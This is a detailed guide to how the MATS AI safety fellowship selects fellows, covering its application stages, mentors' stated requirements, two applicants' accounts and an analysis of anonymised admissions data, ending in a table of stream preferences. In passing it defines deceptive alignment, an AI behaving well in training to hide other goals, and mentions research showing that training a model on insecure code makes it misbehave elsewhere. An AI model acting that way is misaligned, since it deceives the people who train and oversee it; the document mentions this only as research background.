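# What MATS and its mentors look for in applicants

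## How MATS admits fellows and the criteria it publishes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs people new to this research with established researchers, called mentors, for twelve weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley or London. The programme grew out of a small pilot in late 2021. In August 2026, when it opened applications for the winter 2027 round, MATS reported that it had 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

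According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, winter 2027 fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, plus travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. They also get a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work and $16,000 for technical work. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor and regular help from a research manager, a MATS staff member who keeps the project moving. Afterwards, they can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of those who apply get one.

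MATS says in its guide *How to get into MATS* that it selects about 4–7% of applicants. The range probably reflects two ways of counting. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave both in a January 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said MATS accepted 4–5% of everyone who submitted the first form for the previous programme, and 6.5–7% of those who completed applications to particular mentors. Kidd suggested looking at the higher figure, but the lower one is a better guide for someone deciding whether to start an application. The higher figure is also hard to apply to winter 2027, because MATS now rejects some applicants before they reach the mentors.

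### Who decides

Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS divides the work of selection through a "chain of trust", deferring to others on what it cannot judge well itself. A committee of senior researchers and heads of organisations judges who should be a mentor. For summer 2026, 275 people applied to mentor, about 30 advisers reviewed them, and MATS rejected roughly 80%. The accepted mentors then choose the fellows, with some input from MATS. Mentors' needs differ widely, so fellows have never all had to meet the same standard. In its FAQ, MATS likens the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

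MATS itself now plays a larger part in selection. For cohort 8.0, in summer 2025, it told candidates that each mentor would review applications independently, based mainly on answers to the mentor's questions and on prior relevant research. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS admissions, reports that MATS used a partial central review in cohort 9.0 and a fully centralised one in cohort 10.0, the summer 2026 round. Advice from people who applied in 2025 or earlier therefore leaves out a stage at which MATS can now reject applicants.

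Kidd also told Into AI Safety, "We are picking the best people," as opposed to those whom the programme would improve most. MATS wants fellows who can quickly go on to lead research and supervise others, because Kidd thinks the field's main shortage is of mentors. An applicant who would learn a great deal from MATS but starts from further back therefore has a weaker case than one who is nearly ready to work alone.

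### The winter 2027 process

Applications ran from 18 August to 6 September 2026. In the first stage, applicants choose one or more of the programme's seven tracks, or broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Founding and Field-Building, and Biosecurity. They give their background, two answers of about 200–600 words each, and contact details for two referees. Some tracks add one to three questions. Applicants also take a 20-minute reasoning test covering numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning, which MATS says requires no special preparation. The test seems to be a recent addition, since *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant accepted for autumn 2026, lists only a résumé, two essays and referees for this stage. MATS advises setting aside a few hours, and more when applying to several tracks. Its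 estimate for summer 2026 was one to two hours.

Applicants who advance in the Empirical track, the largest, next take one or two standardised assessments in September. These cover technical implementation and research taste, meaning judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours, so applying becomes much more time-consuming at this stage. Only those who do well enough go on to choose streams, each of which is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants who advance in the other six tracks choose streams without taking the assessments.

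Applicants to a stream answer its questions, usually briefly, though some mentors want a longer research proposal. They can apply to any number of streams within the tracks where they have advanced, and empirical applicants also rank the streams they would like to join. MATS contacts referees only at this second stage, and only about selected candidates. Referees fill out a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter. Naming a famous but distant acquaintance probably helps little, because specific questions are hard to answer about someone the referee barely knows.

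From October to early November, mentors read the applications to their streams and rank the people they would take. Many use interviews or work tests (timed tasks that imitate part of a researcher's job), which vary by stream. A final matching then combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own. Each successful applicant gets one offer, even if several streams wanted them, so applicants benefit from ranking streams honestly and carefully. MATS scheduled offers for early to mid-November and the start of the programme for 19 January 2027.

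At every stage, applicants may not use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write any part of the application unless a particular test or form explicitly allows it. MATS says it monitors for LLM use and may disqualify applicants it catches. The rule mentions only writing, so it is unclear whether applicants may use a model to check a draft for errors, and it is safest not to use one on the text at all.

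The ban does not match how people in the field work. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that they have to use AI all the time and need to be very proficient at it. He said MATS was considering tests that permit AI, but that such tests are harder to design and check. Some mentors already allowed it in their own tasks. For the Empirical track, MATS asks for a solid understanding of Python "with and without AI coding tools". Applicants therefore need to be able to work both ways, and need to check each test's instructions to see which applies.

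### The published criteria

MATS gives its most general description of the strongest candidates in *How to get into MATS*. They show commitment to its mission, and they have credible references and a record of research or of competence relevant to their chosen stream. The mission is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. MATS wants people who care about that in particular, not just about having a career in AI, and expects them to know the main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe before they apply. Mentors look for evidence that a person learns quickly, does strong research and gets results. Publications, blog posts and open-source projects all count as evidence.

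Commitment is the easiest criterion to claim, and MATS makes it somewhat more specific for the Empirical track. In its autumn 2026 description of the track, MATS says that fellows should be able to explain why a line of experiments would reduce the risk from the most advanced AI, not only why it would make a good publication. A 400-word answer can show how well an applicant does this. In the same description, MATS describes the essential requirement as the ability to design and run experiments on language models or similar systems and to iterate quickly on the results. Formal education and seniority matter less in this track than in others.

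The policy and governance track requires quite different skills. *Policy and Governance*, MATS's description of the track, mainly calls for people who can reason and write clearly about how to govern advanced AI. It lists law, economics, history and journalism among the backgrounds of strong past candidates.

In a January 2026 post, three days before applications for summer 2026 closed, MATS wrote that fellows who thrive tend to be comfortable with open-ended problems, to reason well outside their own subject, and to be willing to drop their first idea. They also tend to work independently but know when to ask for help. MATS added that people who mainly want a structured curriculum, a line on their résumé or tightly defined tasks may want to reconsider.

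### Is experience necessary?

In its FAQ for winter 2027, MATS welcomes applicants of all backgrounds and levels of experience and says that "prior AI safety experience is not required". In its January 2026 post, however, MATS describes a more demanding ideal. The "ideal applicant" understands AI safety about as well as someone who has finished a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches the subject online, and is strongly motivated to make a career in the field. They have also done technical research, "generally at a postgraduate level", or have experience in policy research or a background suited to it.

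The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because an applicant can have research experience without having worked in AI safety. For example, a physicist with a doctorate who has never worked in AI safety but took a BlueDot course last spring would fit the January description exactly. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* provides a real example. Its writer had no machine learning or AI safety on their résumé, but had a first-author paper on automated planning and two mathematics papers, one of them written with a well-known figure in the field.

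Fellows don't have to be postgraduates either. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet and about 15% already hold a PhD; the median age is 27. MATS urges people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion, and says several past fellows applied without much hope and got in. But they are few compared with the thousands of people MATS must have turned down to reach 631 alumni at such acceptance rates. "Not required" is best read as describing who may apply, not who is likely to get in, and a person with no research experience in any subject should expect a low chance of admission.

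### What Kidd said about selection

Kidd's January 2026 interview with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution is the fullest account of selection by someone who runs it, though the process has since changed. The conversation was friendly, and both said on air that Labenz has donated to MATS and that MATS has sponsored the podcast. Kidd described a review of CVs and, for some streams, a test on CodeSignal, a commercial platform for timed programming tests. Kidd said MATS prefers to evaluate applicants on a problem the mentor has designed, because that comes closest to the actual research. The example was a ten-hour project for Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind. Where this is impractical, MATS uses proxies that Kidd admitted are less specific than they should be.

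Labenz then asked how much mentors care whether an applicant keeps up with the literature. Kidd replied that it varies and that "costly signals" matter most, meaning evidence that is hard to fake because it takes real work to produce. Kidd's examples were good research, a deliverable of some kind, and a strong reference from an important person. Breadth of knowledge does not currently count for much in selection, mostly because mentors do not ask for it, and Kidd thought this might be a weakness. But an applicant who does not know what deceptive alignment is (the worry that an AI system might behave well in training only to hide other goals) could do badly with mentors who work on that problem.

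In introducing the episode, the host, Labenz, said that some tangible research output is "for practical purposes a requirement" for getting in, but Kidd never went that far. Kidd did say that people need a great output with their name on it, but he was talking about finding a job in AI safety after the fellowship. He also mentioned fellows without degrees who are simply outstanding engineers, and MATS's published criteria accept competence relevant to the stream as an alternative to a research record.

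Research output is not a formal requirement, and some streams probably don't expect it informally either. It is still the surest way to meet several of the criteria at once. A finished project shows that the applicant can do research and gives them something concrete to write about in the long answers, and whoever supervised it can serve as a referee. An applicant without one has to make the case through tests and essays alone, which is hard given the numbers.

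### Building a profile

MATS therefore advises future applicants, first of all, to get research experience. It suggests joining a programme such as SPAR, which matches people with mentors for remote projects, or PIBBSS, a fellowship that leans towards more speculative research. A master's degree or PhD under a strong supervisor also works, as does an independent project. Kidd explained in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that applicants do best to arrive with experience of the kind of research they hope to do at MATS, and to think of the fellowship as something like a postdoc. He added that fellows with prior research experience do much better on average.

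To build technical skills, MATS recommends practising software and machine-learning engineering and attending bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good. It also advises working through coding challenges before applying to a stream that screens for programming, though this advice may be becoming outdated. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports that the autumn 2026 coding test was not the usual puzzle type and was hard to prepare for. Building and running real experiments is a safer use of time, since it also gives applicants something to show.

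MATS tells people to publish blog posts and share their findings to build a track record and cultivate strong references. A mentor can check a public write-up in minutes, and a researcher who has read it and replied may later serve as a reference.

Kidd recommended that everyone take the BlueDot course or an equivalent, less to help them get in than to help them avoid a bad fellowship. Without that background, a fellow may start a project and then discover that they do not know where the gaps in the field are or how their work fits into it. Kidd sees MATS as only a stepping stone, and a fellow who finishes with nothing good to show has a harder time getting hired.

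The last piece of advice is to apply again after a rejection, which does not count against an applicant. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. It has run three rounds a year since 2026, so the wait is short. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026, and the programme runs from 1 June to 20 August.

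## What mentors ask for and what applicants met

Mentors choose their own fellows, so MATS's general criteria are only a partial guide. Most mentors describe who they are looking for on their stream's page. They revise these pages between rounds, and reading the current versions before choosing streams is the easiest way to avoid a poor match.

### What mentors put on their stream pages

Mentors in the Empirical track especially value speed. In autumn 2026, eleven researchers at the AI company Anthropic shared a stream and a single application. They said on MATS's *Anthropic* page that they wanted "generally someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic and mentors separately, explains on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page for winter 2027 why he looks for speed. He also values a good sense of what to try next, but he enjoys steering projects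 and finds that easier than teaching someone to work fast from scratch. For streams like these, a few finished experiments probably help an application more than an ambitious plan.

The OpenAI mentors had a longer list for autumn 2026. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page, fellows had to be able to complete something substantial during the programme, such as a paper, a dataset or a production-quality tool. The mentors valued close overlap with the interests of one or two of them more than a broad interest in safety. They preferred people with experience of LLM experiments and strong Python, or with earlier work in one of the stream's areas. For the stream's more conceptual projects, they would accept strong writing and analysis instead. So even a stream in the Empirical track may have room for someone who is not mainly an engineer.

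Theory mentors hardly mention speed. Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how agents reason, act and trust one another. MATS's *Abram Demski* page lists two essentials: the ability to read and write proofs, and some fluency in probability and expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the value of their possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Demski would also like applicants to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

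Demski describes the quality of a match as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If each skill were rated out of ten, someone with five in both would score 25, while someone with nine in one and one in the other would score nine. Demski doesn't apply the formula strictly, and might still accept a deep philosopher who knows hardly any mathematics, even though they would have trouble with proofs.

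Two other theory mentors look for different things. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, selects mainly for clear reasoning. The work is abstract, and MATS's *Richard Ngo* page recommends it mainly to people with strong mathematics who have read some of Ngo's writing on the subject and found it interesting. George Robinson, a former number theorist, wanted mathematical maturity and good technical communication in autumn 2026. MATS's *George Robinson* page lists machine-learning experience as an optional extra.

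In the Policy and Governance track, McKenna Fitzgerald of the think tank RAND wants to draft AI laws before a crisis creates demand for them. MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald* page therefore lists knowledge of how the US Congress works and of current AI bills, strong writing, intellectual curiosity, intellectual independence and a willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes. Fellows need enough technical knowledge to question assumptions about AI systems, but the page does not list coding. Among the track's other mentors listed by MATS, one who works on military escalation wanted "intellectually curious and honest" fellows, and another wanted good writers who could take a piece of research from start to finish.

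The SL5 Task Force, which is designing data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, has the most demanding requirements. Its mentors want at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering, or similar experience. They also expect applicants to have led research, technical work or people, for example on a successful project with two or more others. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* page, people who need heavily structured guidance are a bad fit. MATS as a whole welcomes applicants with all levels of experience, but not every stream does.

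Independence comes up in every track, though it can mean different things. The SL5 mentors expect fellows to propose their own ideas. One empirical mentor picks the possible projects in advance and tells fellows not to expect to pursue their own, but still wants them to run experiments and settle low-level details with little help. An applicant who writes at length about a personal research agenda would impress the SL5 mentors more than the empirical mentor.

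None of these mentors mentions conscientiousness by name. The closest match is on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, where mentors working on physical defences against engineered pathogens hope for a "dogged attitude". Above all, they want someone who tries many approaches to a problem, such as contacting experts and companies or building a prototype. They say a background in physical science or engineering may help but isn't necessary.

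### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings. He has supervised about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. He chooses them through a separate process in which every applicant does a small research project, the kind of test Kidd said MATS prefers where practical.

Nanda's stream also has its own application schedule. For summer 2026, applications were due on 23 December 2025 and decisions around 12 January. The stream opens earlier than the others to make room for a five-week training phase, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list. Anyone hoping to work with Nanda in summer 2027 should look for a separate call rather than wait for the general applications.

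Nanda described the task most fully in August 2025, for the winter 2026 round. Applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability and spent about 12 hours on it, 20 at most. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit, and they could take up to two more hours to write an executive summary. They submitted the summary with a full write-up of what they had learned. Nanda also accepted work applicants had already done, but held it to a higher standard.

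Nanda's ideal application "teaches me something new". To do that, an applicant picks a hypothesis about how a model works, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly. For example, if a model gives wrong answers to a certain kind of question, the applicant in a good submission might propose a cause, test what should happen if that cause is real, and then try just as hard to find another explanation. Nanda looked for clear writing, technical skill, scepticism, pragmatism, and good taste in choosing problems and next steps. An applicant could presumably show all of these with a neat negative result, but not with a striking result they never tried to challenge.

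The choice of problem matters too. By August 2025 Nanda had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. Nanda preferred studies of their high-level behaviour or practical uses of interpretability, and held basic science to a higher standard. Applicants were also advised to start with the obvious method. Nanda warned, for example, that people easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts, when something simpler would work as well. Applicants who judged Nanda's interests by older papers could therefore have chosen badly.

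Unlike MATS in its general application, Nanda strongly recommended using LLMs for code and writing. He wanted to see how well applicants would do as researchers with the tools they would use in practice. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of their work, and Nanda promised to reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

About 32 applicants who submitted good projects went on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they prepared part-time, mostly by teaching themselves and doing small projects together. They then spent two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them for the twelve-week in-person programme, largely based on their sprint projects. There, each pair wrote a paper and met Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

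About three in four people who reached the exploration phase did not get a place with Nanda. Some found the competition very stressful, and a full-time job could make it hard to take part. In cohort 8.0, five of the people who didn't advance with Nanda found other MATS mentors. Nanda also helped eight to ten of those who didn't advance, possibly including some of these five, to write papers based on their sprints. Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take.

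Nanda defends the long task as a way to find the best people, "not just those who look good on paper". A project shows how someone handles a problem now, even if they have had few chances to build a strong CV. As evidence, Nanda cites cohort 8.0, in which five of the eight fellows arrived with little experience of mechanistic interpretability. By the halfway point, some had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in other ways.

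That shows newcomers can pass the task and then do well. It's weaker evidence that a review of CVs would have missed them, because someone new to interpretability may still have an impressive record. Nanda's four most recent cohorts at the time included seven undergraduates and five former software engineers, but also 13 machine-learning master's students, PhD students, recent PhD graduates and postdocs. A proper test of the claim would compare the people chosen by the task with those reviewers would have chosen from CVs alone. Nanda admits that the method is still very noisy. It also favours people who can find 12 to 20 spare hours, though Nanda tried to design the task so that even unsuccessful applicants would learn from it.

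### What seven mentors valued in 2022

An older set of interviews covers who did well after getting in. As a contractor for MATS, Akash interviewed seven current or former mentors and reported the conversations in *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* (2023). Akash asked which fellows from the summer and autumn of 2022 had been most promising, what had made them stand out, and what the others lacked.

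Mentors valued perseverance, resourcefulness and concrete ideas about AI safety, among other qualities. They also mentioned research communication and skill with language models, and they thought that fellows undervalued reading. Akash noticed that junior people, by contrast, often worried that they weren't clever enough or didn't have a PhD.

One reader suspected that mentors were being polite, since it is awkward to say that the better fellows were the smarter ones. Akash accepted that this could play a part, but had listened for more tactful ways of saying it, such as better judgment or research taste, and had rarely heard them. Another reader, who had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years, would almost always choose someone outstanding at two or three of the listed skills over an olympiad champion who was merely decent at them. This supervisor assumed that every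 candidate could already do well in a science degree at a good university, so the comparison is little evidence of how much raw ability it takes to get that far.

Most of these qualities still appear on the 2026 pages. The biosecurity mentors want doggedness, Robinson and Fitzgerald want good communication, and the OpenAI mentors prefer experience with language models. The requests about reading are now narrower. Ngo wants people to have read particular work, and Fitzgerald expects them to follow the policy debate, but these mentors don't ask for wide reading. That fits Kidd's remark that breadth of knowledge matters little in selection. Breadth may matter more once the work starts. Another reader of Akash's post was struck by how little fellows read and recommended reading much more, especially in neighbouring fields.

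### An applicant with five offers

Two people who received offers have described their applications in detail. Their accounts show what happened at each step, but not what failed for other applicants, and someone else may have done the same things and received no offers.

The earlier applicant applied to cohort 6.0, in summer 2024, when there were 40 mentors to choose from. Twelve invited the applicant to interview and five made offers, which the applicant later learned was unusual. The process took 31 hours and included nine interviews in one week. The applicant took another opportunity instead of joining MATS.

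Written answers seemed to matter less than the applicant had expected. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors, and only three of them offered an interview. Most interview offers came from other mentors, including one whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer.

The applicant's record probably mattered a lot. Mentors were most interested in two projects: WMDP, a benchmark used in research on making language models forget dangerous knowledge, and tests of AI autonomy at the evaluation organisation METR. They asked less about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's own interests counted for much more than other experience.

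Skipping the questions is still risky. MATS named the answers as one of its two main criteria for cohort 7.0, the round that followed, and again for 8.0. A missing answer may not hurt someone with two well-known projects, but it would hurt most applicants' chances. Applicants in 2024 also didn't have to pass the central review.

Interviews usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes, though one took 75. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked nothing and offered to answer questions. The applicant had studied mentors' papers closely and later wished they had spent more of that time thinking up research ideas and follow-up experiments. Some mentors had moved on to topics unrelated to their published work, but reading up on subjects such as adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail) still helped.

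Even then, the interpretability stream held no interviews and relied heavily on its research task, as Nanda pointed out in a comment on the account.

### An applicant without machine-learning experience

The more recent applicant joined the OpenAI stream in autumn 2026 (cohort 11.0) with no machine learning on their CV. They did have papers on automated planning and mathematics. They were also doing a software engineering internship at a well-known company, which they thought was a good sign of general coding ability. In its call for the next round, MATS welcomed technical researchers new to machine learning if they could show strong reasoning and research potential, and this applicant fits that description well.

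They got in for reasons other than their test results. The coding assessment took about an hour and a half and required them to write ways of evaluating text produced by a language model. They found the instructions confusing and the AI assistant provided poor. They scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the scores other applicants had posted online. A low score evidently didn't rule someone out in that round, though it's impossible to tell from one case how much it hurt.

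A separate test of research taste, about as long, presented a fictional situation involving AI. The applicant had to suggest hypotheses and decide which to follow up first. The test seemed to reward careful reasoning without overconfidence. The applicant felt they had done reasonably well but never learned their score.

The applicant then had about a week to finish the stream applications. They answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words over 20 to 25 hours. Eight of the nine streams rejected them. The applicant later recommended applying to three to five streams and favouring those where one application reaches several mentors. They particularly regretted writing about 1,000 words for a stream at Meta whose work didn't excite them much.

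MATS's advice seems to have changed. *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, a MATS page for winter 2026, told people that they "can and should" apply to every stream that interested them. By autumn 2026, according to the applicant, MATS was saying that extra applications didn't improve the results much. The two pieces of advice are compatible for someone with plenty of time, but with only a week, a person who needs two hours for a good answer, as this applicant did, has to choose which streams to apply to.

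The applicant's answer for OpenAI described an experiment in detail, including which models they would use, how they would evaluate them, and how different intermediate results would change their plans. During the interview, they got the impression that this answer was the main reason they had been invited. For Anthropic, they had written one answer about a technique that was very popular at the time, and they suspected that many others had chosen it too. They now advise picking a less crowded topic and proposing something that the original paper doesn't already suggest. The advice is sensible, but the applicant was only guessing at why Anthropic rejected them. It is safer to conclude that detail helps, because the OpenAI mentors wanted people who could carry out a project, and a detailed plan helps to show that.

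The applicant and the person with five offers had almost opposite experiences with written answers. A plausible explanation is that written answers matter most when the CV doesn't already show relevant research. Two cases aren't enough to confirm this, especially since the process changed in the two years between them.

The interview lasted 25 minutes. OpenAI had sent a paper the day before, and the applicant gave a short presentation on it, then discussed their research interests. Preparing the presentation helped, especially thinking about what the interviewer would want from it. The applicant had also read the interviewer's past papers, which didn't help because they never came up. The applicant was less prepared to discuss their own written answer and wished they had reread it.

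So both applicants spent too much time on mentors' old papers and too little on the ideas they would have to discuss. Their interviewers seem to have tested whether they could think through research aloud more than whether they remembered facts. A good way to prepare is to reread one's own proposal, work out what might go wrong with it, and think of two or three experiments to run next.

The autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours and thought that about 24 would be enough for someone similar. The first form took about two hours, and much of the remaining time comes only after an applicant advances. This applicant had also applied to the Astra fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship that year, and both had rejected them.

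## What the admissions data show

The best evidence on how applicants who get in differ from the many more who don't is MATS (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses of anonymised MATS records from cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. It is dated 10 May 2026 and was meant to help plan admissions for cohort 11.0. It has no named author and is on a website separate from MATS's own. Its technical notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so AI probably did at least part of the work.

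The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are more reliable because they come directly from the records. Even the tables show only what correlated with success, since nobody ran an experiment. Someone who copies one trait of successful applicants won't necessarily get the same results.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The records are most detailed for cohort 10.0, in summer 2026. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

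| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

"Engaged" means that a stream invited the person to an interview or work test, or ranked them. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

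A language model did the first screening, which removed fewer than one in ten applicants. The biggest cut came next, when a model graded the remaining applications against set criteria and MATS sent mainly the highest scorers on to the streams. This eliminated 1,187 people. Between them, the two steps removed nearly two-thirds of all applicants before stream review. MATS doesn't mention grading by a model in its description of the winter 2027 process, so this may have changed. Stating relevant experience plainly is still sensible, because a central grader may not know a subfield well enough to infer it.

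Of the people who chose the Empirical track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 5.2% for Theory and 3.8% for Policy and Strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, and an offer counted towards every track they chose, so these figures don't show which track was easiest to enter.

### How the composite score worked

For the Empirical track, MATS decided who reached the streams mainly by a composite score from 0 to 4. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

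Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier depended on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they had applied to. It was 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one. It applied only to research skills.

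Suppose a hypothetical applicant is rated 2 for machine-learning engineering and 3 for research, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. Their technical execution score is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.5, which contributes 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.875 to the composite. Soft skills contribute another 0.45. If their research is directly relevant, it contributes 1.5, for a total of about 2.83. The total falls to 2.60 if the research is in an adjacent field and to about 2.23 if it is in a distant one.

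The average among empirical applicants at the stream stage was 2.46, so relevance alone could move this person from well above average to below it. Technical skill couldn't easily make up the difference, because a full extra point in all three technical ratings would add 0.35, less than the 0.60 lost to the distant match. An applicant from another field therefore had good reason to look for streams close to their existing research, or to do a project in the new field before applying.

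MATS chose the weights by judgment. When *Are the composite weights right?* fitted weights to the streams' actual choices, research rose from 50% to 57% of the total, mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. The fitted weights predicted the choices only slightly better than MATS's weights, and the sample included only 65 people whom streams had ranked. Everyone in the sample had already reached the streams, many partly because of their engineering ratings. The zero weight therefore doesn't show that mentors don't care whether a fellow can train a model.

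One measure of how well the composite predicted the streams' choices is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom streams ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Random scores would give 0.5. Across all empirical applicants the AUC was 0.82, but that is partly circular, since people with low scores rarely reached a stream. Among applicants who reached one, it was 0.68, which is useful but leaves much of the mentors' choices unexplained.

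The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support the collection's recommendation of a firm cut-off at around the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants at the stream stage. The stated reason is that almost nobody below the cut-off gets ranked. Streams ranked 37.9% of the top tenth and only 1.6% of the fourth tenth from the bottom, but they also ranked 30.4% of the third tenth from the bottom and 19.0% of the bottom tenth. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table. Applicants who reached the streams with a middling central score could still be ranked.

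The policy and governance tracks rated applicants on analytical communication instead of technical execution. Research skills still mattered most. According to *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the research rating had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for analytical communication. Streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with a research rating of 2 or lower, so good writing evidently didn't make up for weak evidence of research.

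### What went with being ranked

One of the largest differences was between applicants with and without a referee from an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6% of those with one and 7.2% of those without, according to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The gap was smaller for referees from academic AI and machine learning, at 11.3% against 7.1%. The written summary describes government referees as a bad sign, but the table shows that streams ranked 12.2% of applicants with one and 8.3% of those without.

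Much of the advantage probably comes from the work that led to the reference. Applicants usually get a referee at an AI safety organisation by doing a project there, which also improves their CV and their knowledge of the field. Among empirical applicants who had reached the streams, having this kind of referee had an AUC of only 0.57 as a predictor on its own. An applicant who has done good research under a physicist should probably keep the physicist as a referee rather than switch to an AI safety researcher they have met twice.

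Applicants also put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely they agreed with a reference ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least and 15.1% of the fifth who agreed most, and the rate rose steadily in between. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* also reports that the number of kinds of activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a stream ranked them, with an AUC of 0.53. Years of involvement in the field did somewhat better, at 0.60.

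Another introductory course is therefore unlikely to help someone who has already taken one. The risk ordering is harder to interpret, because people who agree with MATS may understand the field better or may just have learned its usual opinions, and it's impossible to tell which from the score.

The test of research taste gave information that the composite score did not. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 empirical applicants who took the test. Streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's for these applicants, but scores on the two were almost unrelated, and a person with an unimpressive CV could do very well on the test.

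Streams could choose whether to use the test, and the people who took it already had higher composites than those who didn't, so the percentages don't apply to every applicant. MATS marked another 24 people as having cheated by misusing AI tools. Their average score was almost the same as the top group's, but streams ranked only three of them.

MATS ran written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it could check. On the question that the most applicants answered, streams ranked 5.1% of people whose answer was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer appeared human. Technical governance applicants had the highest share of flagged answers, at about half.

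The lower success rate may mean that graders penalised text that sounded like AI, that the text was worse, or that weaker applicants used AI more. Pangram also makes mistakes, and may be especially likely to flag people who use AI only to correct their English. Writing their own answers probably doesn't hurt applicants' chances. The collection recommended stating the policy on AI use more clearly, which MATS now does by banning LLM writing.

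The autumn 2026 applicant who wrote to nine streams later recommended three to five. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that in cohort 10.0, only 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams were ranked anywhere, compared with 18.7% for three to five streams, 17.5% for six to ten and 26.8% for 11 to 15. The summary attributes this mostly to stronger applicants applying to more streams. But in the model that includes both the number of streams and the composite, the number of streams has the larger weight (0.28 against 0.19).

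Some of the remaining advantage must come from having more chances, and some from qualities that the composite misses. The figures are a good reason to apply to more than one stream when several fit. They provide little evidence that a hurried answer for a tenth stream is worth writing, especially since the jump from one or two streams to three was much larger than any later increase.

Streams also ranked a higher share of returning applicants (15.2%) than of first-time applicants (6.2%), according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Those who came closest the first time may be the most likely to try again, so reapplying with an unchanged CV may not help much. The figures fit MATS's assurance that a past rejection doesn't count against anyone.

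### Different streams, different skills

The composite used the same weights for every empirical stream, but the streams' choices varied a lot. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares interpretability streams with capability-evaluation streams, which test whether models can do dangerous things, and with control and oversight streams, which look for ways to keep AI systems in check. In the table below, a positive number means that applicants with a higher rating were more likely to be ranked by that group, after accounting for the other four ratings.

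| Rating | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

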